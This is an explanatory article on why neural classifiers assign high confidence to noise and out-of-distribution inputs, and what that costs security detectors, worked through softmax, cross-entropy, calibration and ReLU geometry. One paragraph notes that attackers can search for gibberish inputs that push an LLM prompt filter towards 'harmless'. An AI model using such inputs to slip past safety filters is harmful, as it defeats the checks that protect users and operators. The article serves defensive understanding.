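# Confident false positives on noise inputs in neural classifiers, and what they cost in security

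## Noise inputs, confidence and the kinds of false positive

A neural classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. Security systems use neural classifiers to find weapons in camera images, attacks in network traffic and impostors at a login. The standard design assigns every input to one of its classes, even if the input belongs to none of them, and often gives that class a high probability. Random noise can therefore set off an alarm when there is no threat, or give a stranger access to somebody else's account.

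In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They gave it 10,000 images of random noise, with each pixel drawn independently from a bell curve. None of the images showed a digit, but the network assigned some digit a probability above 50% on 98.35% of them. On those images, the probability averaged 92.8%.

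### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score for each class, called a logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits f_1 to f_K into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(f_k) / sum_j exp(f_j)

The class with the largest p_k is the label that the network outputs, and that largest p_k is the network's confidence. Take a camera classifier with three classes:

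| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 4 | 54.60 | 0.936 |
| Phone | 1 | 2.72 | 0.047 |
| Umbrella | 0 | 1.00 | 0.017 |

The exponentials add up to 58.32, so the confidence for "gun" is 54.60 / 58.32 = 0.936. If the gun logit rises from 4 to 6, confidence rises to 0.991. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes many high-confidence errors to this fast growth of the exponential, because small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a lot, which makes an even spread over the classes rare.

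The formula also discards the overall level of the logits, because only the differences between them affect the probabilities. Logits of −96, −99 and −100 produce exactly the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, so a classifier can be as confident when all three scores are very low as when they are high.

A classifier's confidence in its top class is at least 1/K, where K is the number of classes. This floor is 0.1 for ten digits and 0.001 for the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier can therefore label noise without being confident in the label. When *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) put 100 random-noise images through Inception-v4, an ImageNet network, the top class was "kite" with an average probability of about 0.08, which is about 80 times the floor but far below any sensible alarm threshold. The 0.5 threshold in the digit experiment is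 a convention. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) also uses it, because a class above 0.5 has more probability than all the others combined.

Training adjusts the logits to reduce the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that shrinks as the probability of the correct class rises, but it does so only for the training examples. Those examples come from the training distribution, which for MNIST consists of digits written by American census staff and high-school students, scaled and centred in one particular way. An ordinary input comes from the same distribution, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from another. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) use the term "closed-set assumption" for the common premise that every later input will be ordinary.

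### Noise inputs and their neighbours

A noise input is an OOD input with no meaningful content, such as random pixels, random bytes or a random feature vector (the list of numbers a system uses to represent a face or a voice). People confuse it with four other sources of error. For a classifier like the digit network, asking whether the input has a correct label among the known classes clears up most of the confusion.

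An ordinary input with some noise added still has a correct label, whereas pure noise has none. A blurred or speckled 7 is still a 7, but according to *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025), even light Gaussian noise can cause a misclassification. The remedy for such errors is a classifier that copes with the noise. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe this difference as one between covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the classes stay the same, and semantic shift, where inputs come from classes absent from training. Most work on OOD detection addresses semantic shift.

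An adversarial example also keeps its right label, so Yang and colleagues place it under covariate shift. It is an ordinary input plus a small change chosen to do the most damage. How the change is chosen matters more than its size, which Goodfellow and colleagues explain with a unit that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products. If every value shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. Random shifts mostly cancel. Their expected effect is zero, and their typical effect is ε·m·√n if all weights have the same magnitude. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the chosen change therefore has 28 times the typical effect of a random one of equal size.

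When classes overlap, an input may have two defensible labels. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) gives the example of a digit somewhere between a 1 and a 7. The classifier should divide its probability between the two labels, and softmax can learn to do this. The same paper argues, however, that a softmax layer does not by itself become less confident far from the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish label uncertainty (which class is right?) from OOD uncertainty (does the input come from the training source at all?). Low confidence is therefore a poor sign of OOD input. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) tested networks trained on a mix of clear and deliberately ambiguous digits, then gave them pictures of clothing. The softmax probabilities were about as spread out for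 many of the ambiguous digits as for the clothes.

The remaining case is the unfamiliar input, which is real but of a kind absent from training, such as the traffic of a newly released application. Like noise, it has no right label among the known classes, but it does have structure, some of which may match what the network uses to tell its classes apart. Li and colleagues describe a classifier for cats and dogs that receives an airplane. It may output "cat" or "dog" with high confidence if the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs, even if it looks like neither.

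*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) tested digit classifiers separately on noise, clothing, handwritten letters and adversarial images. One change to the training lowered confidence on noise and clothing, but much less on letters, which resemble digits, and it helped little on adversarial images. A result for one group is therefore weak evidence about the others.

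Two older terms still appear in the literature. "Rubbish class examples" are degenerate inputs that a person would place in none of the training categories. Designers of handwriting recognisers in the 1990s already allowed for a background "rubbish" class, and Goodfellow and colleagues adopted the term for their random images. "Fooling images" comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). In one version of their method, they started with random pixels, mutated them, and kept the changes that raised the network's score for a class. Within 200 generations, an MNIST network's median confidence reached 99.99% on images that still looked like static.

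Such an image looks like noise, but someone has to search for it using the network's scores. Goodfellow and colleagues considered the search "overkill" given how well random draws did, though they allowed that ImageNet might need it. Nguyen and colleagues' results support that exception. On an ImageNet network, the same pixel-by-pixel method reached a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes.

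### Five inputs from security systems

A camera frame of pure static, from a broken sensor or a lost signal, is a noise input. A grainy photograph taken at dusk is an ordinary input with noise added, as long as a person could still make out the scene. Rejection rules, which screen out inputs judged to be out-of-distribution (OOD) instead of classifying them, tend to wrongly reject such photographs. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading methods easily mistake altered images of known classes for OOD ones. A rule tuned to catch static may therefore discard much of what a camera records at night.

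Network traffic is harder to sort. A payload (the data that a packet carries) with a few bits flipped in transit is an ordinary input with noise added, while one that arrives completely scrambled is noise. An encrypted payload carries a message, but its bytes look random without the key. It counts as an ordinary input if the classifier was trained on encrypted traffic. Otherwise, it is an unfamiliar input that looks like noise but comes from a real application.

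A prompt filter is a classifier that screens text before it reaches a language model. A random-looking string could be noise from a testing tool, a real password or access key that a user pasted in, or an adversarial input that an attacker found by searching for gibberish that pushes the filter towards "harmless". The characters alone may not be enough to distinguish these cases.

In October 2025 a gun detector at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a bag of Doritos as a gun. Its confidence was 90 per cent, according to an unadjudicated complaint described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. The image was not noise, and the vendor says in CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* that it closely resembled a gun. That suggests overlap between two classes, with this image near the border. If the training images contained nothing like a shiny packet in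 a hand, "unfamiliar input" would be the better description. Neither the complaint nor the vendor's account settles which description fits.

For a two-class gun detector, "no gun" is the correct label for both a bag of crisps and a frame of static. Whether an input has a correct label therefore can't distinguish the two kinds of false positive, so one has to look at what the training data contained.

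### Three uses of "false positive"

A false positive is an input that a system wrongly labels as its target. In a threat detector, which detects attacks or weapons, a false positive is a false alarm. Authentication systems verify legitimate users, so a false positive there is a false acceptance, meaning the system accepts an impostor or a random input as the user.

Research on rejection rules uses "false positive" in a way that can mislead a security engineer. Yang and colleagues treat ordinary inputs as the positives, so a false positive is an OOD input that the rule lets through to the classifier. An engineer who connects the same rule to an alarm will probably use the term for the opposite mistake, an ordinary input that the rule flags. Readers need to know which class counts as positive to interpret a published false positive rate.

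The usual measure in this research is FPR@95, the share of OOD inputs that pass a rejection rule when its threshold is set so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass. If 950 of 1,000 ordinary images pass and so do 600 of 1,000 OOD images, FPR@95 is 60%. Li and colleagues tested logit-based rules on 14 ImageNet models and found an average FPR@95 of over 60%. At this threshold, the system also wrongly rejects the remaining 5% of ordinary inputs.

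AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a random ordinary input above a random OOD one. It needs no threshold. Suppose three ordinary inputs have confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two OOD inputs have 0.90 and 0.60. The ordinary input ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Overlap between classes can lower AUROC considerably. Li and colleagues got only about 0.6 when they compared ImageNet photographs that fit several classes at once with images of unknown classes.

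A classifier can have a good AUROC and still be very confident on noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel report that one digit classifier gave Gaussian noise a mean confidence of 91%, yet its confidence ranked digits above noise with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually scored higher still. AUROC also ignores how rare one kind of input is, which they give as a reason to report other measures too. This is a serious omission for a gun detector when only one in several million frames shows a real gun.

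### Which label the noise receives

A confident label on noise becomes a false alarm or a false acceptance only if that label triggers an action, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether noise will set off an alarm. Suppose a frame of static passes the rejection rule and the school's gun detector labels it "no gun" with 0.97 confidence. An OOD researcher would count this as a false positive, but the school would receive no alert.

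False positives on noise are also unevenly distributed across labels. In the digit experiment, 45.3% of the false positives from the network with maxout units were 5s and none were 8s. If "5" had been the alarm class, about 4,450 of the 10,000 random images would have raised an alarm at the 0.5 threshold, compared with none if it had been "8". Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar imbalance with another network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. About half of that network's false positives on noise were frogs, and none were airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks. The distribution could well differ for another network, so an operator would have to run this test on the detector in use.

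If noise is never classified as the alarm class, the operator has some protection against broken cameras and garbled packets, but much less against an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues took random images and moved each a single small step in the direction that raised the probability of a chosen CIFAR-10 class. Averaged over the ten classes, the step succeeded 75.3% of the time. It succeeded 24.7% of the time for "airplane", the hardest class and one that plain noise had never produced, so an attacker who can keep trying new random images would need about four tries on average.

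## Why cross-entropy training leaves the answer to noise open

The digit network that labelled nearly half of its false positives on noise as 5s was never trained on images of static. Training corrected only its mistakes on digits, so its output on static is a side effect of fitting the digits.

Training computes the loss only at training inputs. Softmax divides a fixed total of one among the known classes. When a network can classify all its training data correctly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Together, these facts imply that confidence on noise is unconstrained. It need not be high, and some networks become less confident on noise without any special training.

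### The loss covers only the training inputs

For N training examples with inputs x_i and correct labels y_i, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −(1/N) · sum_i log p_{y_i}(x_i)

where p_{y_i}(x_i) is the softmax probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 for the correct class costs 0.105, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.693, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6.

The cross-entropy loss is a sum with one term for each training input. Two networks that give the same outputs on all N inputs therefore have the same loss, even if one classifies static with a confidence of 0.1 and the other with 0.99. Fitting the digits changes the output on static, because the same weights process both, but no term in the loss depends on that output.

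More training data from the same source doesn't help. With unlimited data the loss becomes an average over the training distribution:

L = ∫ p_train(x) · [−sum_k q_k(x) log p_k(x)] dx

Here p_train(x) is the density of training inputs at x, and q_k(x) is the share of those inputs that belong to class k. Where p_train(x) is zero, the network's output does not affect the loss. Random pixels almost never form a handwritten digit, so training on a million more digits would add almost no penalty for confidence on noise.

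Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Known Meets Unknown* that models trained only on known classes often have no mechanism for regulating their confidence on other classes. The same problem arises with noise inputs.

### A fixed total and no "none of these"

Softmax probabilities must sum to one over the classes, so the network can't answer "none of these". The fixed total doesn't force the network to be confident, though, because it can always split the probability evenly over the classes, which is the least confident output softmax allows.

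Cross-entropy with softmax also doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) proves that the loss goes to zero as the gap between the correct logit and the others grows, whether the correct logit rises or the others fall. With ten classes, the loss is about 0.0004 whether the correct logit is 10 and the other nine are 0, or the correct logit is 0 and the other nine are −10. Low logits across all classes could signal that the input resembles no known class, but this loss doesn't train the network to use them that way.

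With separate yes/no outputs, the class probabilities don't have to sum to 1. Each class gets its own sigmoid, a function that turns one logit into a probability between 0 and 1, so all ten probabilities can be near zero together. If each output has its own cross-entropy loss, the level of the logits also affects the loss. In the example with the correct logit at 0, the correct class would get a "yes" probability of only 0.5 and add 0.693 to the loss. In the example with the nine wrong logits at 0, those nine classes would together add 6.2.

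When Goodfellow and colleagues gave their digit network ten separate sigmoid outputs, the share of noise images on which some class passed 50% fell from 98.35% to 68%, with an average confidence of 87.9% on those images. If each output had passed 50% (a "yes") on half of the noise images, independently of the others, 99.9% of images would have received at least one "yes". The outputs therefore seem to have leaned towards "no", perhaps because "no" is the correct answer for about nine in ten training digits. But each output learned to answer "no" only from images of other digits, never from noise, and most noise images still received a confident "yes".

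Goodfellow and colleagues describe the traditional defence as adding a constant output for a rubbish class. Suppose the camera classifier from the previous section had a fourth class, rubbish, with its logit fixed at 0. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 for the other classes would still give "gun" a probability of 0.92, but logits of −96, −99 and −100 would now put almost all the probability on rubbish. This defence works only if noise produces low logits, which training on the known classes alone does not ensure.

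### Why the logits keep growing

The remaining premise concerns separable data, meaning data that some setting of the weights can classify without error. A small detector shows what happens. It measures two features of each input, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and computes a single logit for "malicious":

z = w(x1 + x2 − 1)

The probability of "malicious" is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the same as in a two-class softmax whose logits differ by z. Benign training data are at (0.2, 0.2) and malicious data are at (0.8, 0.8). The decision boundary is the line x1 + x2 = 1 for every positive w. The logit is −0.6w at the benign point and 0.6w at the malicious one, so the loss per point is log(1 + exp(−0.6w)).

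| | w = 4 | w = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per training point | 0.087 | 0.000006 |
| Confidence at the training points | 0.917 | 0.999994 |
| Uniform noise labelled malicious | 50% | 50% |
| Uniform noise labelled with over 95% confidence | 7% | 73% |

Confidence passes 95% when the logit is more than log 19 = 2.94 away from zero, which means x1 + x2 must differ from 1 by more than 2.94/w. For w = 4 that threshold is 0.736, and the points beyond it form two triangles in opposite corners of the square, each with an area of (1 − 0.736)²/2 = 0.035. For w = 20 the threshold is 0.147 and each triangle has an area of 0.364. Accuracy on the training data is perfect for both values of w, but an alarm that requires 95% confidence in "malicious" would go off for 3.5% of uniform noise at w = 4 and 36% at w = 20.

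The same example shows that high confidence on noise isn't inevitable. With w = 20, we can multiply the logit by a factor that equals 1 at the two training points and falls to 0 within a distance of 0.1 of each. The loss stays at 0.000006, but at least 93% of uniform noise now gets a probability of exactly 0.5. A flexible enough network could learn either function, and both give the same loss.

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017), the growth of the weights is a theorem. The proof begins with any set of weights that separates the classes. Moving the current weights a little in that direction increases the margin of every training example, so the loss always has a downward slope and no finite weights can minimise it. Gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps downhill, therefore lets the weights grow without limit. After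 t steps they are roughly

w(t) = ŵ · log t

plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ points in the direction that keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Soudry and colleagues prove a similar result for several classes with softmax.

Logarithmic growth is slow. If gradient descent adjusts only w in the two-feature detector, starting from zero with small fixed steps, w takes about 13,000 times as many steps to reach 20 as to reach 4. The theorem describes the limit of endless training, and an engineer who stops earlier will have smaller weights. It also applies to linear classifiers, and Soudry and colleagues extend it to deep networks only in restricted cases, such as training a single layer after the on/off pattern of the hidden units has stopped changing.

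Their experiment with a full network on CIFAR-10 nevertheless follows the predicted pattern. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the size of the last layer's weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5, and training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. Validation error, measured on photographs held back from training, fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. Validation loss rose even though the network made fewer mistakes, because it made the remaining ones with greater confidence.

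Recent theory supports this account and adds detail. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly growth in the size of the weights, with a slow rotation towards the widest margin. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) studied the weight updates of small networks trained on addition modulo 113. After training accuracy reached 100%, the updates aligned strongly with a direction that multiplies all the logits by a constant, which lowers the loss without changing any predicted label.

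Prieto and colleagues also found that limited numerical precision eventually stops this growth. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than 2^−23 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. A two-class softmax therefore outputs a probability of exactly 1 once the logits differ by about 16, and the example stops contributing to training. The two-feature detector would reach that point at about w = 27. Growth in a production system may well stop much sooner, because they chose tasks that networks memorise easily and mostly trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

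Real classes often overlap, but a classifier can still separate the particular examples in its training set. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a linear classifier with at least as many features as training examples, even when the labels are partly random, so that no classifier could be right every time. The weights then grow as before. If training continues indefinitely, the expected loss on new data is unbounded and the probabilities stay wrong by an amount that doesn't vanish. Stopping at the right moment avoids both problems, but in the proof that moment depends on the true parameters, which an engineer doesn't know.

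Early stopping and weight decay both limit the size of the logits, and Wu and colleagues prove that the two methods lead to weights of comparable size. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) instead trains a classifier that refines its answer over several rounds. The early rounds are ambiguous, and confident mistakes there greatly increase the loss, so the best logit scale is finite. On CIFAR-10 the method matched the accuracy of standard training. All three methods limit the logits through ordinary training data. None adds a term for noise, and a two-feature detector held at w = 4 would still be over 95% confident on 7% of noise inputs.

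### Calibration and its limits

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the inputs it classifies with 0.9 confidence should belong to the predicted class. Cross-entropy encourages calibration on ordinary inputs. If seven in ten training inputs with the same features are malicious, giving the malicious class a probability of 0.7 minimises the average loss on those inputs.

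Softmax estimates the probability of a class given the features and given that the input came from the training distribution. The second condition is easy to forget because it always holds in an ordinary test.

Suppose the benign and malicious inputs of the two-feature detector are spread around their original two points instead of sitting exactly on them. Each class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.17 in each feature, cut off at the edges of the square, and the two classes are equally common. The correct logit is then the log of the ratio of the two densities, which is 0.6(x1 + x2 − 1)/0.17², or about 20(x1 + x2 − 1), so the detector with w = 20 is almost perfectly calibrated. Because the classes overlap, with enough data the loss has a minimum near w = 20 and the weights stop growing there. The detector still labels 73% of uniform noise with over 95% confidence.

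So even a well-trained network without runaway logits can be confident on noise. The detector's output at (0.95, 0.95) is correct assuming the input is either benign or malicious traffic of the usual kind, but a random feature vector is neither.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) writes the missing condition into the formula. Let d(x) be the probability that x came from the training distribution. For a common measure of error called the Brier score, the answer that does best in the worst case is

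p(y | x) = d(x) · p(y | x, ordinary) + (1 − d(x)) · 1/K

If a two-class detector is 99% sure that x is malicious and d(x) = 0.01, it should report a probability of 0.01 · 0.99 + 0.99 · 0.5 ≈ 0.505. A standard classifier learns only p(y | x, ordinary). According to *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a typical deep network bases its confidence on the input's distance from the decision boundary, which is no substitute for d(x).

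Engineers often correct calibration after training with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T chosen on held-out ordinary data. If the two-feature detector had overshot to w = 40, it would be over 95% confident on 86% of uniform noise. Fitting T on held-out data would give T = 2, which brings w back to 20 and lowers that share to 73%. Temperature scaling would not lower it further, because at T = 2 the probabilities are already right for ordinary inputs.

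No single correction would suit every kind of unusual input. Qadeer, Chau and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Trends in Out-of-Domain Confidence*, compared a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on three groups of inputs, each with an average confidence of about 0.86. The network was right on 47% of photographs that had partly faded to a constant colour, 25% of photographs with added noise, and 11% of pictures of house numbers, where it could match the label only by chance. A value of T that made average confidence match accuracy for one group would leave it wrong for the other two.

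Qadeer and colleagues also made copies of each test set with increasing amounts of noise, ending in pure noise. As noise increased, confidence generally fell for three text classifiers and two CIFAR-10 networks, though it rose slightly in places. A network trained on MNIST digits instead approached 100% confidence, both on random noise and on images of a single constant value. Knowing that a network had undergone standard training was therefore not enough to predict whether its confidence would rise or fall.

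Work on better calibration is also limited to ordinary inputs. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits cross-entropy into calibration error and refinement error, the part that no adjustment of the probabilities can remove. In regularised logistic regression, the two reach their minimum at different settings, so minimising refinement error first and recalibrating afterwards can give a lower loss. In one modelled example, the loss fell by 2%. Both errors are averages over ordinary inputs, so a detector could have the lowest possible value of each and still raise an alarm on noise.

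### How much of the blame belongs to cross-entropy

The evidence suggests that cross-entropy is not the whole cause of confident predictions on noise. A different network trained with the same loss can avoid them, and the same network can still make them when trained with a different loss.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* proves that a radial-basis network, whose units respond only to inputs near stored points, can train with cross-entropy and still approach equal probabilities for all classes far from its data. In Goodfellow and colleagues' noise test, a linear softmax classifier exceeded 50% confidence on 59.8% of images and a deeper maxout network on 98.35%, while a radial-basis network never did. The comparison somewhat flatters the radial-basis network, which averaged only 60.6% confidence even on clean digits, but it still shows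 that confidence on noise depends heavily on the network. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network on noise until it never exceeded 50% confidence on Gaussian images, without harming its accuracy on digits.

Other losses leave the same gap, since Soudry and colleagues' theorem covers any smooth, steadily falling loss with an exponential tail, including the exponential loss. Squared error behaves differently because it has finite targets, 1 for the correct output and 0 for the others, and penalizes overshooting as much as undershooting. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the difference on CIFAR-10 with ten pairs of small networks. The logit vectors had an average length of 11.5 with cross-entropy and 0.78 with squared error, while accuracy was nearly identical at 78.5% and 79.0%. These results fit the theory closely, but they come from a small study by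 one researcher that used an unusual training method called predictive coding and included no noise inputs.

Smaller logits lower softmax confidence even on inputs that a network classifies correctly. If a ten-class network hits its squared-error targets exactly, applying softmax to its outputs gives a confidence of e/(e + 9) = 0.23, even on training photographs. Low confidence on noise would therefore be little evidence of caution in such a network. Shrinking the logits can also discard useful information. When Cacioli divided the cross-entropy networks' logits by about 15, to match the squared-error networks, the AUROC for telling correct answers from mistakes fell from 0.841 to 0.789.

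The two-feature detector gives a fairer comparison. When it is fitted by squared error along the same direction, with targets of 0 for benign and 1 for malicious, its score is 0.5 + (x1 + x2 − 1)/1.2. The weights are finite and the fit is perfect, but 21% of uniform noise scores below 0.05 or above 0.95, and an input at (1, 1) scores 1.33, above the target for malicious data. Support vector machines, which minimise a different loss, and random forests, which have no softmax layer, also accept random feature vectors in authentication tests.

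Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) make a more direct case against cross-entropy in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*. They argue that shape alone can't explain why support vector machines and neural networks differ in robustness, because the two are also trained differently. They prove that cross-entropy can leave the boundary much closer to the training data than necessary when the features occupy only a few of the available dimensions. In one of their CIFAR-10 networks, the last hidden layer's features occupied two dimensions. A loss based on differences between examples of opposite classes widened the gap between the boundary and the data and made adversarial examples much harder to find.

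Their result concerns small changes to ordinary inputs, and they didn't test noise. Moving the boundary would change which label a noise input receives, and perhaps how many noise inputs raise an alarm. It wouldn't penalize confidence in regions without training data, because their loss also sums over training examples only.

Cross-entropy's own contribution is therefore logit growth, which similar losses also cause and which took the two-feature detector from 7% to 73%. Softmax is the reason the network can't answer "none of these", but replacing it with separate outputs left more than two-thirds of the errors in Goodfellow and colleagues' test. Confident answers to noise go unpenalized because the training set contains no noise, and the same would be true of any loss averaged over that set. In regions without training data, a network's output depends largely on how its units extend the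 pattern of the data it was trained on.

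## Why confidence grows with distance from the training data

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), one of the most common components of neural networks, outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. Its graph is two straight lines joined at a corner, so a network of ReLUs is piecewise linear. A straight path away from the training data eventually enters a last linear piece that extends forever, and the logits usually keep changing at a constant rate along it.

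### One linear map for each pattern of active units

Take a small network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units, with weights that keep the arithmetic easy:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

Let h1 be the logit for "malicious" and h2 the logit for "benign". Each unit is either on (positive) or off (zero), which gives four patterns:

| h1 | h2 | Malicious logit | Benign logit |
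|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | x1 + x2 − 1 | x1 − x2 |
| On | Off | x1 + x2 − 1 | 0 |
| Off | On | 0 | x1 − x2 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

The lines x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 = x2 cut the plane into four regions, one for each row. Within each region, both logits are affine, meaning linear in the inputs plus a constant. Crossing a line switches one unit on or off and changes the formula for the logits, but the logits don't jump, because the unit's output is zero at the line.

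A deeper network works the same way. Switching a unit off multiplies its incoming value by 0, and leaving it on multiplies that value by 1. For a fixed pattern, every layer therefore multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, and the whole chain collapses into a single step:

f(x) = Vx + a

The matrix V has one row for each class and one column for each input value. Inputs that share a pattern fill a polytope, a convex region with flat sides. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite, though it can be very large. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, notes that this description also covers convolutions, residual connections, and average and max pooling. The description covers leaky ReLUs too, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant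 instead of zero.

### Following a ray to its last region

Theorem 3.1 of that paper applies when no region's matrix V has two identical rows. In that case, for almost any input x, there is a class k whose predicted probability at the scaled input αx tends to 1 as α goes to infinity.

The proof follows the points αx as α grows. They trace a ray from the origin (an all-black image, for example) through x. A convex region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region can never return to it. Because there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, each logit is a straight-line function of the scale:

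f_k(αx) = α·s_k + a_k

The slope s_k is the k-th row of V multiplied by x. The logit of the class with the largest slope eventually exceeds all the others, and its difference from each of them grows without limit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the confidence tends to 1.

In the small network, the benign logit at the point α(0.35, 0.15) is 0.2α for α ≥ 0. The malicious logit is zero until α = 2 and 0.5α − 1 after that. Beyond α = 2, the malicious logit minus the benign logit is therefore 0.3α − 1, which is positive once α exceeds 10/3.

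| Scale α | Input | Lead of "malicious" | Label and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.7, 0.3) | −0.4 | Benign, 0.599 |
| 10 | (3.5, 1.5) | 2.0 | Malicious, 0.881 |
| 20 | (7.0, 3.0) | 5.0 | Malicious, 0.993 |
| 26.4 | (9.2, 4.0) | 6.9 | Malicious, 0.999 |

With two classes, confidence reaches 99.9% when the lead is log 999 = 6.91, which happens at a scale of about 26.

"Almost any" excludes rays on which the top two slopes tie. Along the x1 axis, the two logits are α − 1 and α, so the lead stays at −1 and confidence in "benign" stays at 0.73 however far the input moves, but any tilt away from the axis breaks the tie.

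The condition about identical rows can exclude a whole range of directions from the theorem. When both hidden units are off, both rows of V are (0, 0) and the confidence is 0.5 throughout the region. If x1 can be negative, this region extends to infinity, and the theorem doesn't apply to directions that stay inside it. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it. They also point out that nobody knows how to enforce it during training.

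The theorem doesn't depend on training, so it applies to random weights as well as trained ones. Cross-entropy therefore doesn't cause the limit, but the logit growth described in the previous section makes confidence approach it at a smaller scale. Doubling the small network's output weights and offsets changes the lead to 0.6α − 2, so confidence reaches 99.9% at a scale of about 15 instead of 26.

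The theorem also doesn't determine which class the network will predict. In the small network, if both inputs are non-negative, the prediction is "malicious" far enough along every ray with x2 above zero, so almost all very large random inputs would set off the alarm. If the two output labels were swapped, almost none would.

### Temperature and averaging

Temperature scaling divides the lead by T, but the divided lead still grows without limit. In the small network, T = 2 moves the 99.9% point from a scale of about 26 to 49, and T = 10 moves it to 234. A higher T moves the point further out but also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs. Hein and colleagues add that a rejection rule based on the classifier's output can't catch these distant inputs, because the classifier's confidence on them is as high as on any ordinary input.

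A Bayesian neural network reduces overconfidence somewhat by treating its weights as uncertain and averaging the predictions that different weights would give. According to *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the uncertainty about the logit of such a two-class network grows as fast as the logit itself along a ray, so the network's confidence tends to a constant below 1, though not necessarily close to 0.5.

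Inputs rarely become unusual through uniform scaling. In a table of measurements, for example, one value may be extreme while the rest are normal. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) let a single feature grow while the others stay fixed. They prove under mild conditions that a ReLU classifier converges to a fixed prediction, and that ensembles and some approximate Bayesian methods have the same problem.

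The fixed prediction can have low confidence. In the small network, if x2 stays at 0.15 while x1 grows, both logits rise at the same rate, so the lead stays at −0.7 and confidence in "benign" stays at 0.67. Because the confidence is the same at x1 = 10 and x1 = 10 million, no confidence threshold could separate a slightly odd input from an extremely odd one.

### Radial-basis networks behave the opposite way

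In the radial-basis network that Hein and colleagues analyse, every training example x_l is a stored point, and the logit for class k is

f_k(x) = sum_l α_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Here γ sets how quickly a unit's response fades with distance, and the weights α_kl set how much each stored point contributes to each class's logit. Far from all the stored points, every exponential is close to zero, so the logits are too, and softmax divides the probability almost equally among the classes.

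Theorem 3.2 states how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let α now stand for the largest such sum. Every class probability lies within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(α / log(1 + Kε))

With γ = 1, α = 10, two classes and ε = 0.01, the inner logarithm is log 1.02 = 0.0198. The right-hand side is then log 505 = 6.22, so r must be at least about 2.5. Beyond that distance, both probabilities are between 0.49 and 0.51. Raising α to 100 increases the required distance only to 2.9, so growing weights do much less harm here than in a ReLU network.

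Radial-basis networks are probably rare because the rapid fading that gives this guarantee also makes them hard to use. Suppose a network's only stored point is a 784-pixel digit, and someone brightens every pixel by 0.1. The image moves a distance of 0.1 · √784 = 2.8, so the network in the example above would be at chance on a slightly brighter copy of its stored image. A smaller γ widens the response, but also the region in which the network can be confident about something that isn't a digit.

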